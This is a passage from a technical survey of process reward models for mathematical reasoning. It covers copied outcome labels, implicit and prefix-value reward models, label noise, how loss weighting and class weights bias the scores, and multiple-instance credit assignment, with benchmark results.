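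In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues already used copied labels. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and compared two kinds of verifier. One predicted the outcome once, after the last token, and the other after every token, which they describe as a value function. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better at choosing among candidate solutions, while the solution-level verifier soon overfitted. They suspect that predicting at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer. However, the solution-level verifier reached a similar level when trained with 20% dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

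Copying the final outcome to every prefix remains a strong baseline. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a 4-billion-parameter PRM trained this way was used to choose among 8 to 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. Its accuracy averaged 73.9% over six policies, compared with 69.1% for a PRM trained on human step labels and 74.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

### The implicit PRM

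Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, get step scores without training on any prefix. Their implicit PRM has no scoring layer. It computes a reward from the probabilities of two language models, the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a copy of its starting point:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

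The factor $\beta$, which they set to 0.05, only scales the reward. As in the policy gradient, the logarithm gives one term per token. Training fits the total to the outcome label with cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, o \log \sigma(r(x, y)) + (1 - o) \log (1 - \sigma(r(x, y))) \,\big]$$

One can also train with the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$, on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. After training, a prefix's score is the sum of the terms of $r$ up to the end of the prefix, and a step's score is the sum of the terms within the step.

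Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and tested selection among 4, 16 and 64 solutions that three policies generated for MATH problems. Accuracy averaged 50.4% for the DPO version and 48.4% for the cross-entropy version. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Selecting solutions by the probabilities the Llama model assigned to them before this training gave 45.8%, compared with an average of 39.1% for a single attempt, so the outcome labels account for less than half of the gain from selection.

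Training the model as a scorer also made it worse at solving problems. The starting model solved 45.2% of MATH500 on its own, and the DPO version solved 25.8%.

### Why the total does not fix its parts

Suppose the implicit PRM gives a correct two-token solution a total score of 2. The loss is $-\log \sigma(2)$, or about 0.13, whether the token scores are (2, 0) or (0, 2). But the prefix after one token has a score of $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88, under the first split and $\sigma(0)$, or 0.5, under the second. Token scores of (5, −3) also give the same loss, although they would mark the second token of a correct solution as a serious mistake.

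The gradient doesn't favour any of these. With respect to each token's score, it is $\sigma(r) - o$, here −0.12 for both tokens. The loss therefore pushes every token's score in the same direction by the same amount, which leaves the reward model with the credit assignment problem it was meant to solve.

Further examples narrow the possible token scores but don't determine them. If a second solution has the same first token but continues differently and fails with a total of −2, token scores of (2, 0) for the first solution and (2, −4) for the second fit both totals. Scores of (0, 2) and (0, −2) fit too, so the score of the shared first token is still undetermined.

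Yuan and colleagues have a proposition that seems to answer this. The probabilities of all completions of a prefix add up to the probability of the prefix, and from this it follows that the prefix's score is

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[ e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \big]$$

The paper calls this an exact expectation of the outcome reward. It is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to the completions with the highest reward. It approaches the ordinary mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. But the derivation works for any two language models, trained or not, because it uses only the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The reward being averaged is the implicit reward, not the true outcome. The formula also determines a prefix's score only if the implicit reward of every possible completion is known, but the training data had only eight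 solutions per problem.

Token scores change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked them through a DPO run and found limited overlap between the fifth of tokens with the largest scores at earlier checkpoints and the top fifth at the end. In a related run that learned a credit weight for each token, the overlap between early and final training was 33.6%. Such changes would be expected if the data don't determine how credit is split among tokens, but the early scores may also be undertrained.

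A ratio of probabilities can measure credit exactly under stricter conditions. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states the identity. Let $p_1(z \mid s)$ be the probability of the next step $z$ among continuations that succeed, and $p_0(z \mid s)$ its probability among those that fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{p_1(z \mid s)}{p_0(z \mid s)} = \operatorname{logit} V(s, z) - \operatorname{logit} V(s), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

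In the pencil solution, the false division lowers the success probability from 0.75 to 0.15, so the odds fall from 3 to 3/17. The false division must be 17 times as common among failed continuations as among successful ones. The identity holds only if $p_1$ and $p_0$ describe the same policy, split by outcome. The two models in an implicit PRM aren't related this way, and the loss doesn't enforce this relation at each step.

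### A loss at every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep the log-ratio but train it on copied outcomes. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) first divides the running total by the number of tokens, because totals tend to grow with length:

$$V_t = \beta \sum_{i \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}, \qquad \bar{v}_t = \frac{V_t}{t}$$

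It then applies a loss to this average after every one of the $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, o \log \sigma(\bar{v}_t - m) + (1 - o) \log (1 - \sigma(\bar{v}_t + m)) \,\big]$$

In the two-token example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) no longer fit equally well, because the first token now has its own loss. For a successful solution, a score of 2 on that token gives a lower loss than a score of 0.

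The margin $m$, which Gao and colleagues set to 5, pushes the scores for prefixes of right solutions above 5 and those for prefixes of wrong ones below −5. This separates the scores, but $\sigma(\bar{v})$ no longer estimates the probability of success. If the score could take any value, the loss would be lowest at $\sigma(\bar{v}) \approx 0.99$ for a prefix with a success probability of 0.60, and at about 0.001 for one with 0.15. Gao and colleagues therefore call the result a prefix score, not a calibrated probability. Even without the margin, their training data would distort the estimates, since they kept one right and one wrong solution for each problem.

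The log-ratio form also limits the scores. The average of $\log(\pi_\phi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the reference model writes cannot be positive, and here the reference model also wrote the training solutions. The average of $\bar{v}_t$ over those solutions is therefore at most 0 at any length, even for a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time. When Gao and colleagues update IPVRM during reinforcement learning, they add the log-odds of solving the prompt to $\bar{v}_t$ inside the loss, which removes this limit.

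IPVRM finds errors better than its predecessors, as its $F_1$ scores on ProcessBench show:

| Base model | Implicit PRM | DPO reward model | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |

Most of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B comes from the loss at every prefix, since IPVRM still scores 37.0 without the margin. The advantage is much smaller on Qwen3-8B, the largest model, where IPVRM also selected solutions only about as well as the implicit PRM, averaging 46.8% against 46.7%. ProcessBench is the harder test because its solutions look different from the training data, which divides the reasoning into tagged actions such as "assess" and "verify".

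These scores use the log-ratio over only the current step's tokens. Using the log-ratio of the whole prefix instead lowers IPVRM's score for locating errors on Qwen3-0.6B to 32.1, even though the whole-prefix log-ratio is closer to what the loss trains.

### Value differences in reinforcement learning

For credit assignment, Gao and colleagues use the change in the running total, $V_{t+1} - V_t$, which is just the log-ratio of the new token. They point out that this is neither a difference between probabilities nor an unbiased estimate of the return. The normalisation adds a complication of its own. Since $V_t = t\,\bar{v}_t$,

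$$V_{t+1} - V_t = \bar{v}_{t+1} + t\,(\bar{v}_{t+1} - \bar{v}_t)$$

A token that leaves the prefix score unchanged at 2 therefore gets a credit of 2, although its true advantage would be 0. Tokens on promising paths get positive credit even when they don't raise the score. Standardising the credits before the policy update reduces this effect but can't remove it when promising and unpromising paths are compared.

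Ordinary reinforcement learning updates only the token that the policy sampled. However, a single pass through the network gives a log-ratio for every possible next token. Gao and colleagues use these log-ratios in Distribution-Level RL (DistRL) to also update unsampled tokens that the policy gave a probability of at least 0.1. On average, only 1.33 tokens per position meet this threshold, and they cover 96% of the probability. The sampled token keeps its GRPO advantage from the answer check, plus a term built from the value differences.

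The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with eight attempts per problem:

| Base model | Before RL | GRPO, answer check only | GRPO with DPO reward model | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
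| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |

IPVRM clearly helped the two Qwen models. The Llama gains are a few tenths of a point, which can't be distinguished from chance without repeated runs. Adding DistRL to IPVRM gains another 0.1 to 1.4 points, about what one would expect when so few extra tokens qualify.

It is much less clear whether the gains come from better credit assignment. For each of 2,500 candidate tokens, Gao and colleagues completed the solution once from that token and compared the outcome with the value difference. The correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. A low correlation was to be expected, because single outcomes are noisy and one token rarely decides a solution. The prefix value itself somewhat predicted the final result, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Gao and colleagues conclude that the value difference is a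 local signal that steers the policy towards text that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model also has to be updated as the policy changes. When the researchers updated it on new outputs without correcting for the imbalance between right and wrong answers, its accuracy soon fell towards chance and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. Shifting the score by the prompt's log-odds and giving more weight to the rarer outcome stabilised training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two corrections together raised DistRL's result from 15.4% to 16.7%.

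### Copied labels as noisy marks

IPVRM accepts that a copied label concerns the outcome. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, treat it as a correctness label that is often wrong, and give the PRM a way to discount it. For each step, the PRM predicts three probabilities that add up to 1, $p^r$ for "right", $p^w$ for "wrong" and $p^b$ for a buffer. The buffer counts towards whichever label the step has:

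$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\big[\, o \log (p^r_k + \beta_k p^b_k) + (1 - o) \log (p^w_k + \beta_k p^b_k) \,\big]$$

Here $\beta_k$ is a random switch that is 1 with probability $p^b_k$ and otherwise 0. Step 1 of the failed pencil solution is a correct multiplication with the copied label 0. If the PRM predicts 0.5 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.4 for the buffer, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30, with the switch off and −log(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.69, with it on, so the bad label does less damage. The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much, because its correctness is most closely tied to the outcome.

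The switch is meant to stop the PRM from putting everything into the buffer, but Sun and colleagues' proof that it does so has the sign of the update backwards. The gradient they derive would move $p^b$ towards 1, where the expected loss approaches 0. The switch can still help in practice if training treats each draw as a constant, because a draw of 0 then pushes probability out of the buffer.

FreePRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without their step labels, reached an average $F_1$ of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for the earlier PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. In tests with a fifth of the data, copying the final outcome label to every step scored 28.5, about the same as using rollout labels on all the solutions. Adding the buffer raised the score to 34.3, and giving the last step more weight produced most of the improvement, raising it to 49.1. The results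 are not very stable, since doubling the data to two fifths lowered the score from 49.1 to 41.7.

### Ties between neighbouring scores

Labelling every prefix with the final outcome ties each prefix's score to that outcome, but not to the scores of neighbouring prefixes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds a connection between neighbouring prefixes for reward models that learn from preferences between two responses. The usual loss for these models, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, uses only the score at the last token, so earlier scores are close to noise. Halfway through the responses, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter reward model favoured the better one in 50.4% of pairs, barely above chance.

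Temporally coherent reward modeling adds two penalties for each response. With $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $K$ for the last token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.01 \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \operatorname{sg}(r_K)\big)^2 + 0.1 \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \operatorname{sg}(r_{k+1})\big)^2$$

The first penalty resembles copying, but uses the model's own final score instead of the outcome label. The second trains each score to predict the next one. The operator sg ("stop-gradient") treats a value as a constant, so training moves the earlier score towards the later one and not the reverse. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so both penalties are lowest when each score equals the expected final score, which is the averaging relation that success probabilities satisfy.

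Accuracy halfway through the responses rose from 50.4% to 78.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 88.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model, while accuracy at the last token barely changed. A 32-billion-parameter implicit PRM reached 78.3% halfway but only 82.6% at the end, where Nikulkov's model reached 93.6%. At the smallest model size, the implicit PRM was more accurate halfway, with 73.6% against 63.5%.

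The gain in locating errors was smaller. With the same mathematics data and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 43.2 for the implicit PRM. Nikulkov's scores can also replace the critic in PPO. Using one frozen model as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, while reward scores on validation prompts were comparable. In tests, the intermediate scores only approximated expected values and were least accurate for short prefixes.

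### Ties between the steps and the outcome

Zhang and colleagues' conditional reward modeling links the steps to the outcome through the product of the steps' validities. Its loss combines the outcome with the position of the first error. For a right solution, maximising the product is the same as copying the label 1 to every step. For a wrong solution, the outcome part of the loss depends only on the product, so it can't identify which step is wrong. In a failed solution of two steps, validities of (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1) have the same product and therefore the same outcome loss, but they place the error in different steps.

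This is why the method also needs the error positions, which Zhang and colleagues took from Math-Shepherd's labels. Without them, it scored 47.0% with 8 candidates but only 38.2% with 128, below the 44.8% from taking the most common of the 128 answers. With the positions, the scores worked well as the only reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% when the reward came from checking the final answer and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM.

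Under conditional reward modeling, a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* allows for recovery. For each step, the PRM predicts the probability $a_k$ that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability $b_k$ that it repairs a flawed one. The probability $g_k$ that the solution contains no unresolved error then follows from the previous one, starting at $g_0 = 1$:

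$$g_k = g_{k-1}(1 - a_k) + (1 - g_{k-1})\, b_k$$

Suppose $g_2$ is 0.95 for the pencil solution, and the incorrect division has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. Then $g_3$ is 0.095. If the next step corrects the division, with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0, $g_4$ rises to 0.91. If the next step uses the incorrect 18, $g_4$ stays low.

The loss is cross-entropy on $g_k$ at each step with a human label, plus cross-entropy between the final $g_K$ and the outcome label. Because $g_K$ depends on every earlier break and repair, the outcome also trains the predictions for earlier steps. The human labels, from a fifth of PRM800K, stop at the first error and so contain no repairs. The PRM must therefore learn about repairs mainly from the outcome labels, which an automatic judge filtered to remove doubtful cases. It seems to have learned this, since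 its repair scores were generally higher for steps that a separate language model identified as repairs.

The ablations compare the two kinds of label within this method. The last column gives the policy's average accuracy after GRPO training in which the PRM supplied rewards only when every attempt at a problem had failed:

| Training signal | Best-of-N | ProcessBench $F_1$ | Reinforcement learning |
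|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both, but outcomes don't train earlier steps | 73.9 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

A PRM trained on outcome labels alone chose among finished solutions almost as well as one trained on both kinds of label, but it scored 9.6 points lower at locating errors. In reinforcement learning, it did worse than GRPO without a PRM, which reached 63.0%.

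## How much each prefix counts in the training loss

A label gives the PRM a target for one prefix. The training loss then adds up the errors on all prefixes, and any way of adding them up lets some prefixes count for more than others. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on prefix $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, most losses for PRMs have the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Papers often leave the weight $w_i$ out of the formula, but how the loss is averaged determines it. For example, a batch might contain one solution with 100 tokens and one with 900, with a loss at every token. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the long solution 90% of the weight. Averaging within each solution first, then across the two, gives each solution half the weight, so each token of the short solution counts nine times as much as a token of the long one.

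The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* divides the total loss by the number of valid steps in the batch, so solutions with more steps count more. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* averages the loss within each solution, as IPVRM does over each solution's tokens. If the loss is computed only at the ends of steps, a batch-wide average gives a solution written as 20 short lines four times as much weight as the same solution written as 5 paragraphs.

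For a flexible enough network, a weight that depends only on the prefix doesn't change the ideal score, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. Averaging within a solution is different. The weight is then $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the finished solution, and the prefix doesn't reveal how long the solution will be. With the outcome label $o$ copied to every prefix, the ideal score becomes

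$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,o/T \mid s\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,1/T \mid s\,]}$$

Suppose a prefix leads to a right answer half the time, and the right solutions have 100 tokens while the wrong ones have 900. The score that minimizes the loss is 0.9, although the success probability is 0.5. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a PRM trained this way will score early prefixes too high. The bias fades towards the end of a solution, where the prefix largely determines the length.

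### Nine hundred labels from one outcome

The reason to average within solutions anyway is noise. If the success probability stays at 0.5 until the last token, the 900 copied labels of a long solution are either all 0 or all 1. Their average has a variance of 0.25, the same as a single label, whereas the average of 900 independent labels would have a variance of about 0.0003. More generally, if the labels' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, then $T$ labels carry as much information about an average as

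$$\frac{T}{1 + (T - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 900 labels this is about 10 if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 2 if $\rho$ is 0.5.

The 1,000 labels in the batch therefore come from only two outcomes, one per solution. Weighting these outcomes 90 to 10 makes their average about as noisy as an average of 1.2 equally weighted outcomes. A developer who copies each solution's outcome to its prefixes has to choose between this extra noise and the bias from the $1/T$ weights. Averaging within solutions is much harder to justify when the labels come from human marks or separate rollouts, because each label then adds some information.

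The correlation also affects testing. If a developer splits the prefixes at random into training and test sets, most solutions will have prefixes in both, and a PRM can do well on the test by memorizing how each solution turned out. Putting all the prefixes from a problem in the same set avoids this.

### How often the policy writes a prefix

Sampling adds a weight of its own. If $d(s)$ is the probability that the policy's output passes through prefix $s$, the expected loss over sampled solutions, with equal weight for every prefix, is proportional to

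$$\sum_s d(s)\, \ell(s)$$

If the policy makes the false division in 5% of its attempts at the pencil problem, 1,000 attempts give 1,000 labels for the prompt and about 50 for prefixes that contain the error. So the PRM learns most about what the policy usually writes. It is least reliable on unusual prefixes, which a search procedure or a newly trained policy may well produce.

The same weighting occurs in GRPO. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) looks at groups in which several outputs begin with the same tokens. The shared beginning acts as a step whose advantage is the average of those outputs' advantages, and its contribution to the loss grows with their number. If six of eight outputs share an opening, that opening counts six times. This is how the policy gradient should behave, because it averages over sampled outputs and so gives common prefixes more weight. The paper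 calls the weighting a flaw because a popular step can crowd out others and harm exploration. Evening out the steps may help exploration, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

### What class weights do to probabilities

Developers also weight labels by class, usually because one label is much more common. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, and Agrawal and colleagues blame this imbalance, together with cross-entropy loss, for PRMs that approve wrong steps. In their comparison, ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of the wrong ones. But GenPRM-7B was better at rejecting wrong steps (73.9%) than at accepting correct ones (52.3%).

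To see what class weights do, count every positive label $w$ times. For a prefix whose label is 1 with probability $q$, the average loss and the score that minimises it are

$$\ell(r) = -wq \log r - (1 - q)\log(1 - r), \qquad r = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 4$, a prefix with $q = 0.2$ gets a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. The formula is simpler in odds, since

$$\frac{r}{1 - r} = w \cdot \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

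The weight multiplies the odds of every prefix by the same factor, as discarding failed solutions does, so it adds $\log w$ to the network's raw output. When $w = 4$, a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores accepts the same prefixes as a threshold of 0.2 on the old scores.

A medical study provides a clean test of this. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. Their data covered 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They fitted models to the original training data and to three artificially balanced versions. Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients, but it made the predicted risks much too high. The excess was between 1.32 and 1.50 on the log-odds scale. The formula predicts 1.44, the logarithm of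 the ratio of benign to malignant cases in the training data.

Balancing raised the share of cancers detected at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192 had a similar effect. A large network with limited data may benefit from class weights in ways that a regression with three predictors doesn't, but the shift in the probabilities should be the same.

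Class weights make sense if they reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a rule for changing the share of negative training examples so that a standard learner makes the best decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A weight of 4 on positives, for instance, suits a developer who considers rejecting a sound prefix four times as bad as accepting a flawed one.

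The shift does more harm in PRMs than in a single yes/no decision, because developers multiply and subtract the scores. For example, if solution A has ten steps with a predicted validity of 0.99 each, and solution B has a single doubtful step with 0.90, the products are 0.904 and 0.900, so A ranks first. Giving the negative labels in PRM800K enough extra weight for both classes to count equally means $w = 0.269/0.731$, or about 0.37. The validities then become 0.973 and 0.768, and the products 0.763 and 0.768, so B ranks first. The weights preserve the order of single steps but penalise long solutions. Subtracting $\log w$ from the raw output before using the scores restores the original probabilities.

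### Masking after the first error

The most common deliberate weighting gives zero weight to every step after the first error, where correctness is hard to define.

Masking also shifts the loss toward the first error. Take a ten-step solution with its first error in step 3. Without the mask, there are two positive and eight negative labels, and seven of the negatives are for prefixes that extend past the error. With the mask, only the first three labels remain, so step 3 has a third of the solution's weight instead of a tenth. This is useful when the PRM is meant to find the first error.

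Combining the mask with averaging inside each solution has a side effect. If the average runs over labelled steps only, an error in step 1 leaves a single label with weight 1, while each label of a correct ten-step solution has weight 0.1. Suppose the network can't tell good first steps from bad ones, and 10% of them are wrong. If the other solutions all have ten labelled steps, its ideal score for a first step is

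$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

so with a threshold of 0.5 it would reject every first step, although 90% of them are right. Averaging over all labelled steps in the batch gives the expected 0.90.

A mask can also remove labels that are probably wrong. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for PRMs in biology, sorts step labels into four patterns of reliability and uses a 0/1 mask to choose which patterns enter the loss, whereas SCAN adjusts doubtful labels by the policy's confidence. *DC-W2S* also picks solutions so that each pattern makes up about a quarter of the data, because easy solutions consist mostly of steps on which agreement is trivial.

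### Targets that start at one half

An early prefix says little about the outcome, so one might want its copied label to count for less. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, instead move the target. With $o$ for the outcome, the target for token $t$ of $T$ is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (o - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

This ramp assigns 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0 to the four steps of the failed pencil solution. It assigns 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 to the steps of the corrected solution that reaches 16.

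One-Token Verification (OTV) scores prefixes without a separate PRM. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to the frozen model that writes the solutions, and these are active only at a special marker token. The marker is placed after a prefix and uses the internal states that the model has already computed for that text, so scoring the prefix takes about as much compute as generating one token. The training loss is squared error, averaged within each solution.

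Lowering an early prefix's weight would leave its ideal score at the success probability $V$. The ramp changes the ideal score. If all solutions have the same length, it is

$$0.5 + (V - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

so a prefix with a 90% chance of success scores 0.6 a quarter of the way through and 0.8 at three quarters. If lengths vary, short correct completions raise the score. Zhuang and colleagues prove this for a loss with equal weight on every token. For example, take a prefix of 300 tokens that succeeds half the time, with wrong solutions 1,200 tokens long. Its score is 0.50 if right solutions are equally long and 0.56 if they take only 600 tokens. The averaging in the actual loss adds the $1/T$ bias on top.

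To test OTV on AIME problems, the researchers sampled 128 solutions per problem, discarded the half with the lowest scores and let the rest vote, weighted by score. With Qwen3-4B, this solved 83.3% of the 2024 problems, compared with 75.4% for a plain majority vote and 79.1% for the best rival method. The ramp itself seems to matter little:

| Target | Weighted vote, 2024 | Weighted vote, 2025 | Best-of-N, 2024 | Best-of-N, 2025 |
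|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copied to every token | 81.4 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 54.3 |
| Linear ramp | 83.3 | 69.3 | 73.4 | 53.9 |
| Ramp that rises once per step | 82.4 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 55.4 |
| S-shaped ramp | 80.1 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 56.4 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The linear ramp leads the copied outcome by less than that in the vote, and the S-shaped ramp is worst in the vote but best in best-of-N. The solution lengths don't match the theory either. Under the equal-weight analysis, training on copied outcomes should produce no preference for short solutions, but on the 2024 problems the verifier trained this way chose solutions averaging 4,340 tokens, against 5,447 for the verifier trained with the linear ramp.

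### Step weights in fine-tuning

The same kind of weight can apply when a language model learns to imitate solutions. To train software agents, developers commonly collect a stronger model's attempts, discard the failed ones and train on the rest, a method known as rejection sampling fine-tuning. For one large dataset, this discards about 61% of the attempts. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, keep the failed attempts but weight each step:

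$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log \pi_\theta(z_k \mid s_{k-1})$$

A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, marks the harmful steps in failed attempts. These steps get a weight of $w_k = 0$, and all others get $w_k = 1$. The harmful steps stay in the text, so the agent can learn how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it. A weight of zero only stops the agent from imitating the mistake, whereas a negative advantage in reinforcement learning would make the mistake less likely.

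The experiments used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts to train a 32-billion-parameter model, and measured how many issues it resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, every step | 28.5% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked in failed ones | 32.2% |
| All attempts, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4% |

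Masking the failed attempts added 3.7 points over imitating everything and 1.3 points over discarding failures. The second gain is small. Slinko and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but they also found that two models trained with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. In their repeated training runs, which used only failed attempts, masking raised the result from 28.5% to 29.7%.

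The last row is harder to explain, since the critic marked only 4.1% of the steps in successful attempts, yet masking them lowered the score by 2.8 points. Perhaps many of those marks were wrong. Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps by hand. The critic found 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it marked as harmful were harmful. The share of false alarms is probably higher in successful attempts, where harmful steps are presumably rarer.

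### A solution as a bag of prefixes

All of these methods fix the weights before training begins. Learnable credit assignment (LCA), introduced by Jia and colleagues, computes them from the PRM's own scores during training and requires only outcome labels. It relies on multiple instance learning, which handles data with labels for groups but not for their members. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) applies this to audio. A label may show that a ten-second clip contains a siren but not when the siren sounds. The clip is a "bag", its short frames are "instances", and the bag is positive if at least one instance is.

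In LCA, the solution is the bag and its prefixes are the instances. A positive label means wrong, so $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the $t$-th prefix contains an error. A solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its prefixes is wrong, so its label is the maximum of the prefix labels. For the failed pencil solution, the true prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, and the solution's label is 1.

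The obvious training method takes the largest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the outcome label. McFee and colleagues explain that only the instance with the largest prediction then receives any gradient, and that early in training this instance is more or less random. Solutions pose a further problem that audio clips don't, because the last prefix contains all the others. A PRM can therefore achieve a perfect loss by judging the last prefix correctly and outputting 0 at all the others. Jia and colleagues saw this happen in a trial run. The PRM's $F_1$ score on ProcessBench's MATH problems rose and then fell, and by the end the PRM had become an ORM, with predictions for failed solutions that stayed near zero until the final step.

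LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted sum in which higher predictions get more weight:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights favour the highest predictions. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the sum approaches the maximum, and for large $\alpha$ it approaches the plain average. McFee and colleagues had already used this formula, with $1/\alpha$ as a parameter that the network learns. For a failed solution with four steps, it combines three sets of predictions as follows:

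| Predictions | Maximum | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (the truth) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on a failed solution pushes $\hat{p}$ towards 1. At $\alpha = 1$, correct predictions therefore have a clearly lower loss than flagging only the last prefix, which prevents the collapse. But flagging every prefix lowers the loss even further. Only the successful solutions counteract this, because they also contain sound prefixes and training pushes the predictions for all their prefixes towards 0.

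The consistency theorem makes this precise. It assumes that there is a constant $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of sound prefixes that occur at all,

$$\frac{P(\text{a solution is wrong and contains a prefix in } S)}{P(\text{a solution is right and contains a prefix in } S)} \le M$$

Then, for a small enough $\alpha$, a PRM minimizes the expected loss if and only if it predicts the true label for every prefix that occurs with nonzero probability. By a second theorem, if the loss of a sequence of PRMs approaches this minimum, their predictions converge to the true labels.

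The assumption is demanding for hard problems, although Jia and colleagues call it mild. If a policy solves an olympiad problem in 2 of 100 attempts, the ratio for a harmless opening shared by every attempt is 49. If the policy never solves the problem, its sound prefixes occur only in wrong solutions, and no $M$ satisfies the assumption.

The proof also needs a lower temperature than the main experiments used. One of its conditions is

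$$\alpha < \frac{1}{2(u + 1)}, \qquad u\,e^u = \frac{N - 1}{e}$$

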